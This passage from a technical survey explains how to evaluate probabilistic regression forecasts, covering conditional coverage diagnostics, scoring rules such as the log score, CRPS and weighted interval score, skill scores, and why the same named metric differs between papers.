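| 50 | 20 | 72.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 61.1% |

Boruah corrects for this by simulating the shortfall that the worst group would be expected to show by chance if a method had equal coverage in every group, and subtracting it from the measured shortfall. The simulation uses the actual group sizes and the method's own overall coverage, so that a method with low coverage everywhere isn't also penalized for uneven coverage. On the smallest of five datasets, with 88 test points in four groups, chance produced a shortfall of 6 to 10 percentage points. This was 65% of the shortfall measured for Mondrian conformal prediction and 37% of that for split conformal prediction. On the two largest datasets, the shortfall from chance was about one point. The correction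 overturned two conclusions of Boruah's earlier study of the smallest dataset.

### Checking the tests against a known truth

Nobody knows the true conditional coverage on real data, so simulation is the best way to find out whether a test works. The researcher chooses the true distribution at every input and can then compute coverage there exactly, without any test outcomes. For example, if the true distribution at one input is Gaussian with mean 21 °C and standard deviation 2.5 °C, an interval from 16.7 °C to 23.3 °C covers 78% of outcomes there. Refitting the model on new training sets also shows how much coverage at that input depends on the training sample. However, a method or test may behave differently on real data that doesn't resemble the simulation.

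Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, used this approach to compare the common tests. Their inputs have eight features, but only the first affects the outcome, whose noise grows as that feature moves away from zero. They evaluated two sets of 90% intervals on 1,500 test points. One set, from split conformal prediction, had a constant width, and its true coverage differed from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. The other used the true quantiles, so its coverage was 90% everywhere.

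| Test | Constant-width intervals | True intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Size-stratified coverage (gap) | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| HSIC | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

None of these tests clearly separates the bad intervals from the perfect ones.

**Clusters.** When there are no natural groups, evaluators often let an algorithm cluster similar inputs, then average the absolute coverage gaps across clusters. Here the clusters depended on all eight features, so each one mixed low-noise and high-noise inputs, and the measured gap was a sixth of the true one. Using more clusters makes the inputs within each cluster more alike but leaves fewer points in each. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) also describes this trade-off.

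**Size-stratified coverage.** This test sorts the test points by interval width, divides them into bins and compares coverage in each bin with the nominal level. It is the interval version of binning by predicted standard deviation, so it is also uninformative if every interval has the same width. The constant-width intervals scored better than the true ones, whose bins had some sampling noise. The test is useful for detecting widths that vary for no good reason, because the widest intervals then cover too much and the narrowest too little.

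**HSIC.** If coverage is right at every input, an interval's width doesn't help predict whether it contains the outcome. Evaluators can therefore measure the dependence between width and coverage without choosing bins. A simple correlation detects only a linear relationship. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is more general, and measures whether pairs of test points with similar widths also tend to have the same result, both covered or both missed. If every interval has the same width, the HSIC is zero however uneven the coverage is. In the summer and winter example, both width-based tests would give the constant intervals a perfect score.

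**Worst-slab coverage (WSC)** is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a minimum share of the test points. A slab is the set of inputs for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two bounds, such as all days with a pressure between 990 and 1,000 hPa. The evaluator usually draws many random directions (sets of weights) and tries all pairs of bounds for each. Because this search covers thousands of overlapping groups, the lowest coverage it finds can be far below the true coverage by chance. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, WSC was 79% for intervals whose true coverage was 90% everywhere, and it still falsely indicated a failure with 50,000 test points.

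Searching for the worst slab on one part of the test data and measuring its coverage on another part removes the bias that comes from doing both on the same data. A perfect method with a 90% target then scores 90% on average, but the result is noisy. With 500 points for scoring and a slab that contains 10% of them, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

- *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) searches 1,000 random directions for slabs with at least 20% of the points, and scores the worst one on separate data.
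- *Colorful Pinball* gives a split of 25% for searching and 75% for scoring.
- *TabReliBench* searches one feature at a time on half the test data and scores on the other half.
- *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) defines WSC as the minimum over slabs with at least 10% of the test points, and adds that WSC doesn't penalise coverage that is too high.

A worst-slab coverage (WSC) of 85% could therefore be an excellent result if the evaluator finds the worst slab and measures its coverage on the same points, but a sign of poor conditional coverage if the evaluator measures coverage on separate data.

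### Adversarial group calibration and random subgroups

Zhao and colleagues proved that no finite dataset can verify adversarial group calibration for a model without randomness, so evaluators use a substitute, which Uncertainty Toolbox implements as a search over random subgroups.

1. Choose a group size, as a share of the test set.
2. Draw 10 random subsets of that size, compute the calibration error of each and keep the largest.
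3. Repeat this 10 times and report the mean and standard error of the largest errors.
4. Do the same for other sizes, 10 by default, and plot the error against group size.

The result depends heavily on group size and the number of draws. For a perfectly calibrated model, the calibration error of a single random group of g points averages 0.31/√g, as in the section on calibration curves. If g is small compared with the test set, the largest error averages about 0.57/√g in 10 draws and about 0.81/√g in 100 draws. For groups of 100 points, these values are 0.031, 0.057 and 0.081. Curves from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same settings and test sets of the same size.

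A more basic problem is that the function takes the predicted means, the predicted standard deviations and the outcomes, but not the inputs, so it can't search for groups of similar inputs. If a model is average-calibrated, its PIT values in a random subset are evenly spread, apart from chance variation, whether or not the model is right about noisy days. The forecaster whose intervals are too narrow on noisy days therefore gets the same curve, on average, as the true distribution. The search measures average calibration with added noise and gives almost no information about the worst group of inputs.

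Chung and colleagues trained networks with different losses and tested them on 100 points. The network trained with the log score had nearly the same average calibration error as the one trained with the CRPS (0.057 and 0.056), but a higher error in small subgroups. They concluded that the CRPS network was better calibrated on smaller subsets of the domain. But the subgroups were random sets of test points, not regions of the domain, and even a perfect model would have a calibration error of about 0.18 in groups of 10. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) reports that training on batches of similar inputs improves adversarial group calibration. The idea is sensible, but random subgroups would be a poor way to confirm it.

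Zhao and colleagues also tested groups that do depend on the inputs. They split the data at the median of each feature, then checked calibration in each half and in the overlap of each pair of halves. This test can detect real failures, such as poor calibration in neighbourhoods with many immigrants in their crime data. It needs a simulated baseline because a dataset with 100 features has 20,000 such groups, and some will look miscalibrated by chance. In the same experiments, isotonic recalibration improved calibration over the whole test set but not in the worst groups.

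### Predicting the misses

Newer estimators don't need groups. Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%, so any real improvement is evidence of uneven coverage. They call this improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) and recommend a version, L1-ERT, that estimates the average absolute gap between conditional and nominal coverage.

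1. Divide the test set into five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four and use it to predict the coverage at every point.
2. If the predicted coverage at a point is above 90%, score 0.1 for a covered outcome and −0.9 for a miss.
3. If it is below 90%, score −0.1 for a covered outcome and 0.9 for a miss.
4. Average the scores over all test points.

In the summer and winter example, a classifier that recognises the seasons scores 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 on average in summer and 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 in winter, which is the true average gap. Picking the wrong side of 0.90 lowers the score, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true gap. The estimate also avoids the folding effect because it never takes the absolute value of a noisy gap, so a perfect method scores around zero instead of above it.

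In the eight-feature simulation, L1-ERT was 0.091 for the constant-width intervals, close to the true value of 0.098, and −0.005 for the true intervals. For a perfect method, the standard deviation of L1-ERT is about 0.3/√n, or 0.008 with 1,500 test points and 0.03 with 100, so modest coverage failures still can't be detected with small test sets.

ERT's main weakness is that a poor classifier makes a bad method look good. On eight real datasets, Braun and colleagues found that gradient-boosted trees recovered an average of 69% of the largest L1-ERT, a tabular foundation model 73% and clustering only 34%. A low ERT is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, and comparisons need the same classifier and test size.

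Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier but use its predicted probabilities directly. Their Conditional Validity Index (CVI) is the average absolute difference between predicted coverage and the nominal level. In four simulations, they ranked nine methods by CVI and compared the ranking with the true one. The weighted Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Because the CVI takes absolute values of noisy estimates, it is likely to be above zero even for a perfect method, so it is safer for ranking methods than for judging one alone.

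Zhou and colleagues split the CVI into a part for low coverage and a part for high coverage. When overall coverage is exactly nominal, the shortfalls and excesses cancel, so the two parts are equal. Both are 0.045 in the summer and winter example. The same framework also provides the share of inputs with low coverage and their average shortfall. These are more informative to report, because a shortfall of 9 points for half the inputs gives the same CVI as a shortfall of 45 points for a tenth of them.

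Colombo proposes measuring the variance of conditional coverage across inputs, which is 0.0081 in the summer and winter example. If the variance is 0.01, at most a fifth of inputs can have coverage below 70% at a nominal level of 90%. Colombo estimates each input's coverage as the share of covered outcomes among its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the sample size, which is only five for a dataset of about 2,000 communities where neighbours are drawn from an eighth of the data. Even with a true coverage of 95% everywhere, a share based on five points has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5 = 0.0095. The four conformal methods in the experiment had estimates between 0.007 and 0.010, so these are probably almost all noise and can't be used to rank the methods.

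## Scoring rules for whole predictive distributions

Proper scoring rules reflect calibration and sharpness in one number, and the true distribution has the best expected score. The three used most often to evaluate regression models are the log score, the pinball loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lower is better for all three here, although some papers flip the sign. The examples below again use the Gaussian temperature forecast with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C.

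### The log score

The log score, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is −log f(y), where f(y) is the predicted density at the outcome and the logarithm is natural. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. The score is then

log σ + ½ log(2π) + z²/2.

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the last penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted spread. If the temperature turns out to be 21 °C, z is 0.5 and the score is 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.13 = 1.74. At 24 °C, z is 2 and the score is 3.61.

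Changing the units of the target shifts every log score by the same amount. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, spreads the same probability over 1.8 times as many degrees, so the density is 1.8 times lower and every log score rises by log 1.8, or 0.59. The difference between two models on the same data is the same in any units, but a single value means little. It can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. In the case study by Chung and colleagues, the true distribution had a mean log score of −0.083.

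Minimising the mean log score on the training data is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model. This is why many probabilistic networks use the log score as their training loss.

### The pinball loss

The pinball loss scores a single predicted quantile. If q is the predicted τ-quantile and y is the outcome, the loss is τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when y is below q. The 90% quantile of the temperature forecast is 22.56 °C. An outcome of 24 °C is 1.44 °C above it, for a loss of 0.9 × 1.44 ≈ 1.3 °C. An outcome of 21 °C is 1.56 °C below it, for a loss of 0.1 × 1.56 ≈ 0.16 °C.

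These unequal weights make the score proper because the expected loss is lowest when a share τ of outcomes falls below q, by the same argument as for the bounds of the interval score.

Papers usually report the average quantile loss over several levels, and the choice of levels affects this average. For a correct Gaussian forecast, the expected loss is 0.40σ at the median, 0.18σ at the 90% quantile and 0.03σ at the 99% quantile. Adding extreme levels therefore lowers the average even if the model is unchanged.

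The interval score is a rescaled sum of two pinball losses. The 80% interval of the temperature forecast runs from 17.44 to 22.56 °C, and for an observation of 24 °C its lower and upper bounds have losses of 0.66 and 1.29. Multiplying their sum by 2/α, which is 10 here, gives an interval score of 19.5. The usual formula, which adds the width of 5.1 to ten times the miss of 1.44, gives the same result.

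### The CRPS

The CRPS compares the predicted cumulative distribution function F with the one a perfect forecaster would give, a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

When the outcome is 24 °C, the perfect probability of a temperature of at most 22 °C is 0. The forecast gives 0.84, which contributes a squared difference of 0.71. At 25 °C the perfect probability is 1 and the forecast gives 0.994, so the difference is almost nothing. Integrating over all temperatures gives a score in degrees. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, list exact formulas for many distributions. For a Gaussian it is

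CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard Gaussian. (A formula with all three signs reversed is for the convention in which higher is better.) At 24 °C, z = 2 and the bracket is 1.909 + 0.108 − 0.564 = 1.453, so the CRPS is 2.91 °C. At 21 °C it is 0.66 °C. A correct Gaussian forecast has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or 0.564σ.

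There is a second way to write the score, which will matter for models that only produce samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. For the temperature forecast, a draw lies 4.03 °C from the outcome of 24 °C on average, and two draws lie 2.26 °C apart. The score is 4.03 − 1.13 = 2.91 °C again. If the model gives only a point forecast, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error.

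The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. For example, if a point forecast is too low by e, all its quantiles are the same number, so the loss at level τ is τe and the average over τ is e/2, which is half the absolute error. Averaging over a finite set of levels approximates the CRPS. With an outcome of 24 °C, the nine levels from 10% to 90% give 3.20 °C instead of 2.91 °C, and the 99 levels from 1% to 99% come within about 1%.

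### The weighted interval score

Since an interval score is a sum of two pinball losses, an average of interval scores over many nominal levels also approximates the CRPS. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommended this for scoring COVID-19 forecasts, which teams submitted as a median m and K central intervals. Their weighted interval score (WIS) is

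WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × (interval score at level 1 − α)] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals. With only the 80% interval, the temperature forecast has a WIS of (2 + 1.95)/1.5 = 2.63 °C at an outcome of 24 °C. The weights α/2 cancel the factor 2/α in the interval score, so the WIS is exactly twice the average pinball loss over the median and the interval bounds.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the forecasts, used 11 intervals with nominal levels from 10% to 98%. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score (WIS) the de facto standard in epidemiological forecasting.

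Those intervals correspond to 23 unevenly spaced quantile levels. Four of them lie beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles, where the losses are small, so the expected WIS for a correct Gaussian forecast is 0.503σ, about 11% below the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores across 26 influenza models, so the gap matters little when every model is scored at the same quantile levels. It does matter if a table lists one paper's WIS beside another paper's CRPS.

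The WIS also splits into the average width of the intervals, a penalty for outcomes above them and a penalty for outcomes below them. In the 2016–17 influenza season, the KCDE and SARIMA models gave one-week-ahead forecasts of similar sharpness, but SARIMA had larger penalties. Its mean WIS was 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for KCDE, even though the coverage of its 80% intervals was closer to the nominal level, at 88% against 100% for KCDE.

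### What a score is made of

The expected value of any proper score splits into three parts:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general form of the decomposition of a forecaster's expected score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of the climatological forecast and depends only on the data. Discrimination is how far the score would fall below that level if each forecast were replaced with the actual distribution of the outcomes that follow it. Miscalibration is how far the forecaster's own score is above the score with those replacements.

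In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues from the first section, the outcome is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and μ itself varies from case to case with variance 1. Two new forecasters also know μ, but one predicts half the true standard deviation and the other predicts twice it.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration (CRPS) | Discrimination (CRPS) | Expected CRPS | Miscalibration (log) | Discrimination (log) | Expected log score |
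|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.234 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.347 | 1.419 |
| Half the true spread | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.610 | 0.807 | 0.347 | 2.226 |
| Twice the true spread | 0.092 | 0.234 | 0.656 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 1.737 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |

The uncertainty is 0.798 for the CRPS and 1.766 for the log score. The irreducible noise is smaller and equals the ideal forecaster's score.

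A score is therefore a poor measure of calibration alone. The forecaster with half the true spread has 90% intervals that contain only 59% of outcomes, yet its CRPS is far better than that of the perfectly calibrated climatological forecaster. In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, test scores kept improving during training while calibration tended to get worse. A lower score on one dataset than on another may only mean that its target varies less.

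The calibration in this split is auto-calibration, which is stricter than requiring a straight calibration curve. The forecaster whose intervals are too narrow on noisy days and too wide on quiet ones has a perfect curve but a positive miscalibration term. The term is therefore useful for detecting such errors, but it is as hard to estimate as auto-calibration is to check. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) explain that if an evaluator applies the definition literally and all forecasts differ, the whole score counts as miscalibration, even for an ideal model. This happens because the "distribution of outcomes" after each forecast is a single outcome, which has a CRPS of zero.

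They pool information across forecasts by assuming that higher forecasts tend to go with higher outcomes. They fit the recalibrated distributions under this constraint and score them, and the resulting three parts are never negative. But because the distributions are fitted to and scored on the same outcomes, even a perfect model will usually get a miscalibration term above zero on a finite test set, as it does with other calibration errors.

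Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove the split for general distributions and show that the calibration part has no unbiased estimator in general. They also point out that the improvement from recalibration is still easy to measure if the recalibration never turns two different forecasts into the same one. The information in the forecasts is then unchanged, so discrimination and uncertainty cancel, and the drop in the mean score is exactly the drop in miscalibration. An evaluator can measure it by subtracting the two mean scores on fresh test data. For example, doubling every standard deviation of the overconfident forecaster in the table lowers its CRPS from 0.610 to 0.564, and the whole 0.046 drop comes from better calibration.

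### Outliers and overconfidence

The log score and the CRPS penalize a bad miss very differently. The table shows both scores for Gaussian forecasts with a mean of 20 °C.

| Predicted standard deviation | Outcome | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 20 °C | 1.61 | 0.47 °C |
| 2 °C | 24 °C | 3.61 | 2.91 °C |
| 2 °C | 30 °C | 14.1 | 8.87 °C |
| 2 °C | 40 °C | 51.6 | 18.9 °C |
| 1 °C | 24 °C | 8.92 | 3.44 °C |
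| 0.5 °C | 24 °C | 32.2 | 3.72 °C |
| 0.1 °C | 24 °C | 799 | 3.94 °C |

In the first four rows the outcome moves away from the forecast. The log score grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS grows in proportion to it. In the last three rows the error stays at 4 °C and the forecast distribution narrows. The log score increases without limit, but the CRPS approaches the absolute error of 4 °C, so it penalizes a wrong, near-certain forecast only a little more than a wrong, less confident one.

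Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out that the log score's quadratic growth comes partly from the Gaussian shape of the forecast. With a Laplace forecast, which has heavier tails, the log score also grows only in proportion to the distance. Part of a model's poor log score may therefore be due to the analyst's choice of a Gaussian.

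The CRPS reacts less than the log score to outliers, but it also reacts less to real calibration errors, so it is only partly safer for messy data. Suppose each of 1,000 test points has a correct Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 1, and a faulty sensor then puts one outcome 20 standard deviations from its predicted mean. The mean log score rises by 0.20 and the mean CRPS by 0.019. If instead every predicted standard deviation were a third too small, the log score would rise by 0.22 and the CRPS by 0.019. Under either score, the faulty reading does about as much damage as a serious calibration error. The CRPS has a clear advantage only for still larger outliers.

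Some evaluators cap the log score instead. The FluSight influenza challenge truncated it at 10, and Bracher and colleagues note that the truncated score is no longer proper. Any outcome with a probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, gets the same maximum penalty, so a forecaster can improve the expected score by moving all of that probability to a likelier outcome.

### Why proper scores disagree

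A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but propriety doesn't determine how much worse a wrong forecast scores. Under the log score, the expected difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth, which is large when the forecast gives far too little density to outcomes that occur. Under the CRPS, it is the integrated squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative distribution functions, which is large when the forecast puts probability far from where the true distribution puts it.

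For the simulated forecasters above, both scores rank the ideal forecaster first, but the log score ranks the overconfident one last, behind the forecaster who knows nothing about the individual case, while the CRPS ranks it second. These rankings are based on expected scores, so more test data would not resolve the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel say that such disagreement is unavoidable and that evaluators must choose a score that suits the application.

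Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, with means of 60 and 80 and standard deviations of about 31 and 27, when the outcome is 190. The first forecast has the better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider distribution makes 190 slightly less implausible. The second has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count is hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, so the second was more useful. Bracher and colleagues add that the log score may be more appropriate when a single badly wrong forecast has severe consequences.

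The scores also weight test points differently. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at one point and 1 at another, and a model gets the spread wrong by the same factor at both. The log score penalises the two mistakes equally, but the CRPS penalises the second ten times as much. A model can thus win on mean CRPS by doing well on the noisiest points. Bolin and Wallin consider this a defect in many applications and propose a scaled CRPS. In the orientation where lower is better, it is

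E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

It is proper, it penalises equal relative mistakes equally, and it needs nothing beyond what the CRPS needs.

In their example, two models predict the first of two outcomes exactly, the first model with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second with 0.1. Both miss the second outcome by more than five standard deviations, and the second model is slightly less wrong. The second model does better on the mean CRPS (1.97 against 2.02) and the mean log score (6.38 against 6.42) because the miss on the second outcome dominates both averages. The first model does better on the scaled CRPS (1.70 against 2.09). Two outcomes are too few to say which ranking is right, and sometimes users want large errors to carry extra weight. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur.

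No scoring rule can reliably detect errors in the far tails of a predictive distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with a completely different tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to the first's. A good mean score is therefore no evidence that a model's estimates for one-in-a-million events are sound.

### Scores from samples

Many models output samples rather than a formula for the predictive distribution. Weather centres run a simulation perhaps 50 times, and Bayesian models produce random draws. The second form of the CRPS suits these models because the evaluator can replace both expectations with averages over the m samples.

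Suppose a model outputs the temperatures 18, 19, 21 and 22 °C and the outcome is 24 °C. These samples are on average 4 °C from the outcome. The distances within the six pairs of samples sum to 14 °C, or 28 °C if each pair counts in both orders. There are two ways to finish the calculation.

- Dividing by 2m² = 32 gives a spread term of 0.875 and a CRPS of 3.13 °C. This is the exact CRPS of a distribution that puts a quarter of its probability on each sample.
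- Dividing by 2m(m − 1) = 24 gives 1.17 and a CRPS of 2.83 °C. This is an unbiased estimate of the CRPS of the distribution that produced the samples.

The first version includes each sample's distance to itself, which is zero, so it understates the spread and makes the score too high. The expected excess is E|X − X′|/(2m). For a Gaussian, E|X − X′| is 2σ/√π (*Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics*, 2024), so the excess is 0.564σ/m. For a correct forecast, the excess is 1/m of the true CRPS, or 10% with 10 samples and 1% with 100.

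A 10% excess can reverse a ranking. In the simulation above, the ideal forecaster with 10 samples would have an expected CRPS of 0.621 under the first version. The forecaster with half the true spread would score 0.610 with thousands of samples, and so would appear better.

The right version depends on what users receive. If they get only the ten samples and treat each as having a 10% probability, the first version scores the forecast they use. If the samples stand in for a distribution, the second version is better, and it is the only fair one when models supply different numbers of samples. The second version assumes independent draws, though. A model that always outputs −100 °C and 100 °C would get a perfect score of zero from it for any temperature between those values, because the average distance from the samples to the outcome and half the distance between the samples are both 100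 °C.

Samples are a worse basis for the log score, which needs a density. The usual solution is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each sample and averages the curves. Jordan and colleagues warn that the result can depend heavily on the width of those curves when the outcome falls in the tails. Suppose the nearest of 100 samples lies 3 °C from the outcome and the rest are too far away to matter. The log score is 10.0 with Gaussian curves of standard deviation 1 °C, and 22.8 with 0.5 °C. For Bayesian models, it is often better to average the exact densities from each draw of the model's parameters. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) surveyed published studies and found all of these approaches in use, so two studies may report different log scores for the same model only because they approximated the density differently.

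### Skill scores

Like interval widths, CRPS values in different units can't be averaged over datasets. A skill score removes the units by comparing the model with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (mean score of the model) / (mean score of the baseline).

A skill of 0 means that the model is no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 is a perfect score. In the simulation, the overconfident forecaster has a CRPS skill of 1 − 0.610/0.798 = 24% relative to the climatological forecast, and the ideal forecaster has 29%. When the climatological forecast is the baseline, skill equals discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty, so it still mixes information with calibration. The highest possible skill also depends on how predictable the target is. Here it is 29%, which would be poor for a target that is easier to predict.

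The skill score also depends on the baseline. If the ideal forecaster is the baseline instead, the overconfident one has a skill of −8%. *EpiFlow* reduces the dependence on a single competitor by computing the ratio of mean WIS for every pair of models and taking the geometric mean of each model's ratios. It uses ARIMA, a classical time series model, as the baseline. This relative WIS depends on which other models took part.

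The skill formula fails for the log score, whose zero point depends on the units. The ideal forecaster's log skill is 1 − 1.419/1.766 = 20%. If the data are temperatures, converting them from Celsius to Fahrenheit raises both scores by 0.59 and lowers the skill to 15%. The difference in mean log score is 0.347 in both units, so it is the better figure to report.

Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The problem is easiest to see when the evaluator divides the forecast's CRPS by the baseline's for each day and then averages the ratios. Suppose the temperature will be 21 °C with probability 40% and 24 °C with probability 60%, and the baseline always predicts exactly 20 °C. A forecast that states these true probabilities has an expected CRPS of 0.72, while a forecast of 21 °C with certainty has 1.8, which is worse. But the baseline's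 error is 1 °C on the cooler days and 4 °C on the warmer ones, so errors on cooler days count four times as much in the ratio. The expected ratio is 0.50 for the true probabilities and 0.45 for the false certainty, so the false forecast gets the higher skill score.

Dividing the model's mean score by the baseline's over a single large test set avoids most of this, because the baseline's mean hardly depends on any one outcome, and models rank the same on that dataset as they do with the raw scores. The risk returns when a benchmark averages skill over many small datasets, where a few lucky outcomes for the baseline can give one dataset a very large weight.

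## Why the same metric gives different numbers in different papers

Two papers can report different values for a metric of the same name, even for the same predictions. Sometimes the difference is only arithmetic, such as a sum in one paper and a mean in the other, and a reader who notices it can convert one figure into the other. In other cases the papers use different formulas, test sets or training procedures, and the figures can't be converted. Most of the examples below use the temperature forecast from earlier sections, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and assume it is correct.

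### Sums, means and squares

Kuleshov and colleagues compute calibration error by summing the squared gaps between the calibration curve and the diagonal at each level, while Dheur and Ben Taieb average the absolute gaps. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the survey cited in earlier sections, gives both the sum of squares and a root-mean-square form. If a model's curve is 0.05 away from the diagonal at every level, the average absolute gap and the root-mean-square are both 0.05, but the sum of squares is 0.025 with 10 levels and 0.25 with 100.

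| Calculation | 10 levels | 100 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared gap | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Root mean squared gap | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sum of squares causes the most trouble because it grows with the number of levels, which the evaluator chooses. For example, Dheur and Ben Taieb give a general formula for the mean of the gaps raised to a power p, and list Kuleshov and colleagues among the earlier papers that used p = 2. But Kuleshov and colleagues use a sum, so the two formulas differ by a factor equal to the number of levels.

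Squaring the gaps also makes an improvement look larger. Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated a network that estimates distances in photographs, and its calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.024, a drop of 56%. The root mean squared gap is proportional to the square root of the calibration error, so it fell by 34%. If they used the levels 10%, 20%, ..., 90%, the root mean squared gap fell from about 0.08 to 0.05.

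Their formula also allows weights. They set all weights to 1, but suggest the alternative of weighting each level by the number of outcomes at or below its quantile. This would make the error depend on which tail is wrong. Suppose one model has five percentage points too many outcomes below its 80% and 90% quantiles and is otherwise calibrated, while a second model, its mirror image, has five points too few below its 10% and 20% quantiles. The faults are equally serious, but the weights are proportional to 0.85 and 0.95 for the first model and to 0.05 and 0.15 for the second, so the first model's error is nine times as large.

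Metric names can also mislead. The expectation of coverage probability error (ECPE) in the survey by Wibbeke and colleagues is the mean absolute gap between nominal and observed interval coverage, which other papers call calibration error. The same survey's quantile calibration error (QCE) tests interval coverage rather than individual quantiles. It sorts the test points into bins by predicted standard deviation and checks how many squared z-scores in each bin fall below a threshold. At the 90% level the threshold is 2.71, which is 1.645 squared, so the QCE measures the coverage of central 90% intervals and can't distinguish misses above the interval from misses below it.

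Sharpness has the same problem. Kuleshov and colleagues report the mean variance of the predictive distributions, while Dheur and Ben Taieb report the mean standard deviation. For the temperature forecast these are 4 °C² and 2 °C, and converting to Fahrenheit multiplies the first by 3.24 and the second by 1.8. The two measures can also rank models differently. If one model always predicts a standard deviation of 2 °C and another predicts 1 °C on half the days and 2.9 °C on the rest, the second is sharper by mean standard deviation (1.95 against 2) but less sharp by mean variance (4.7 against 4).

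### Four versions of CWC

Papers give at least four formulas for CWC, a criterion that combines the coverage and width of intervals. The original formula multiplies the normalised width W by a penalty factor, 1 + e^(−η(c − (1−α))), when the coverage c is below the nominal level 1−α. A lower CWC is better.

*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019), the wind power paper from the section on coverage, prints a different formula and labels it "original". This formula adds the exponential to the width instead of multiplying, so a model with low coverage scores W + e^(−η(c − (1−α))). The paper's proposed replacement equals βW when coverage is high enough and (a + βW) × (1 + e^(−η(c − (1−α)))) when it is not, with a = 0.1 and β = 6.

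Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, use a formula in which higher values are better:

CWC = (1 − W) × e^(−η(c − (1−α))²).

They describe the formula as a modification of the original. *Metrics*, a documentation page for scikit-learn-contrib's Python library MAPIE, gives the same formula but cites the 2011 paper by Khosravi and colleagues without mentioning a change.

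The next table gives all four values for 90% intervals with a coverage of 88% and a normalised width of 0.40.

| Version | Better | Value at η = 50 | Value at the paper's own η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, multiplied | lower | 1.49 | 1.49 (η = 50) |
| Added | lower | 3.12 | 1.75 (η = 15) |
| Replacement, with a = 0.1 and β = 6 | lower | 9.30 | 5.87 (η = 15) |
| Higher is better | higher | 0.59 | 0.59 (η = 30) |

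The confusion has affected the debate about the metric. In the example by Li and colleagues described earlier, CWC prefers intervals with 90% coverage and a width of 0.30 to intervals with 89% coverage and a width of 0.05. The added version does rank them wrongly, with a score of 1.212 for the narrow intervals and 0.300 for the wide ones. The multiplied version ranks them correctly, because the narrow intervals score 0.11 with the same η of 15, or 0.13 with η = 50. The objection therefore applies only to the added version. The replacement metric goes back to multiplying, and its constant a also stops a model from getting a perfect score with intervals of zero width.

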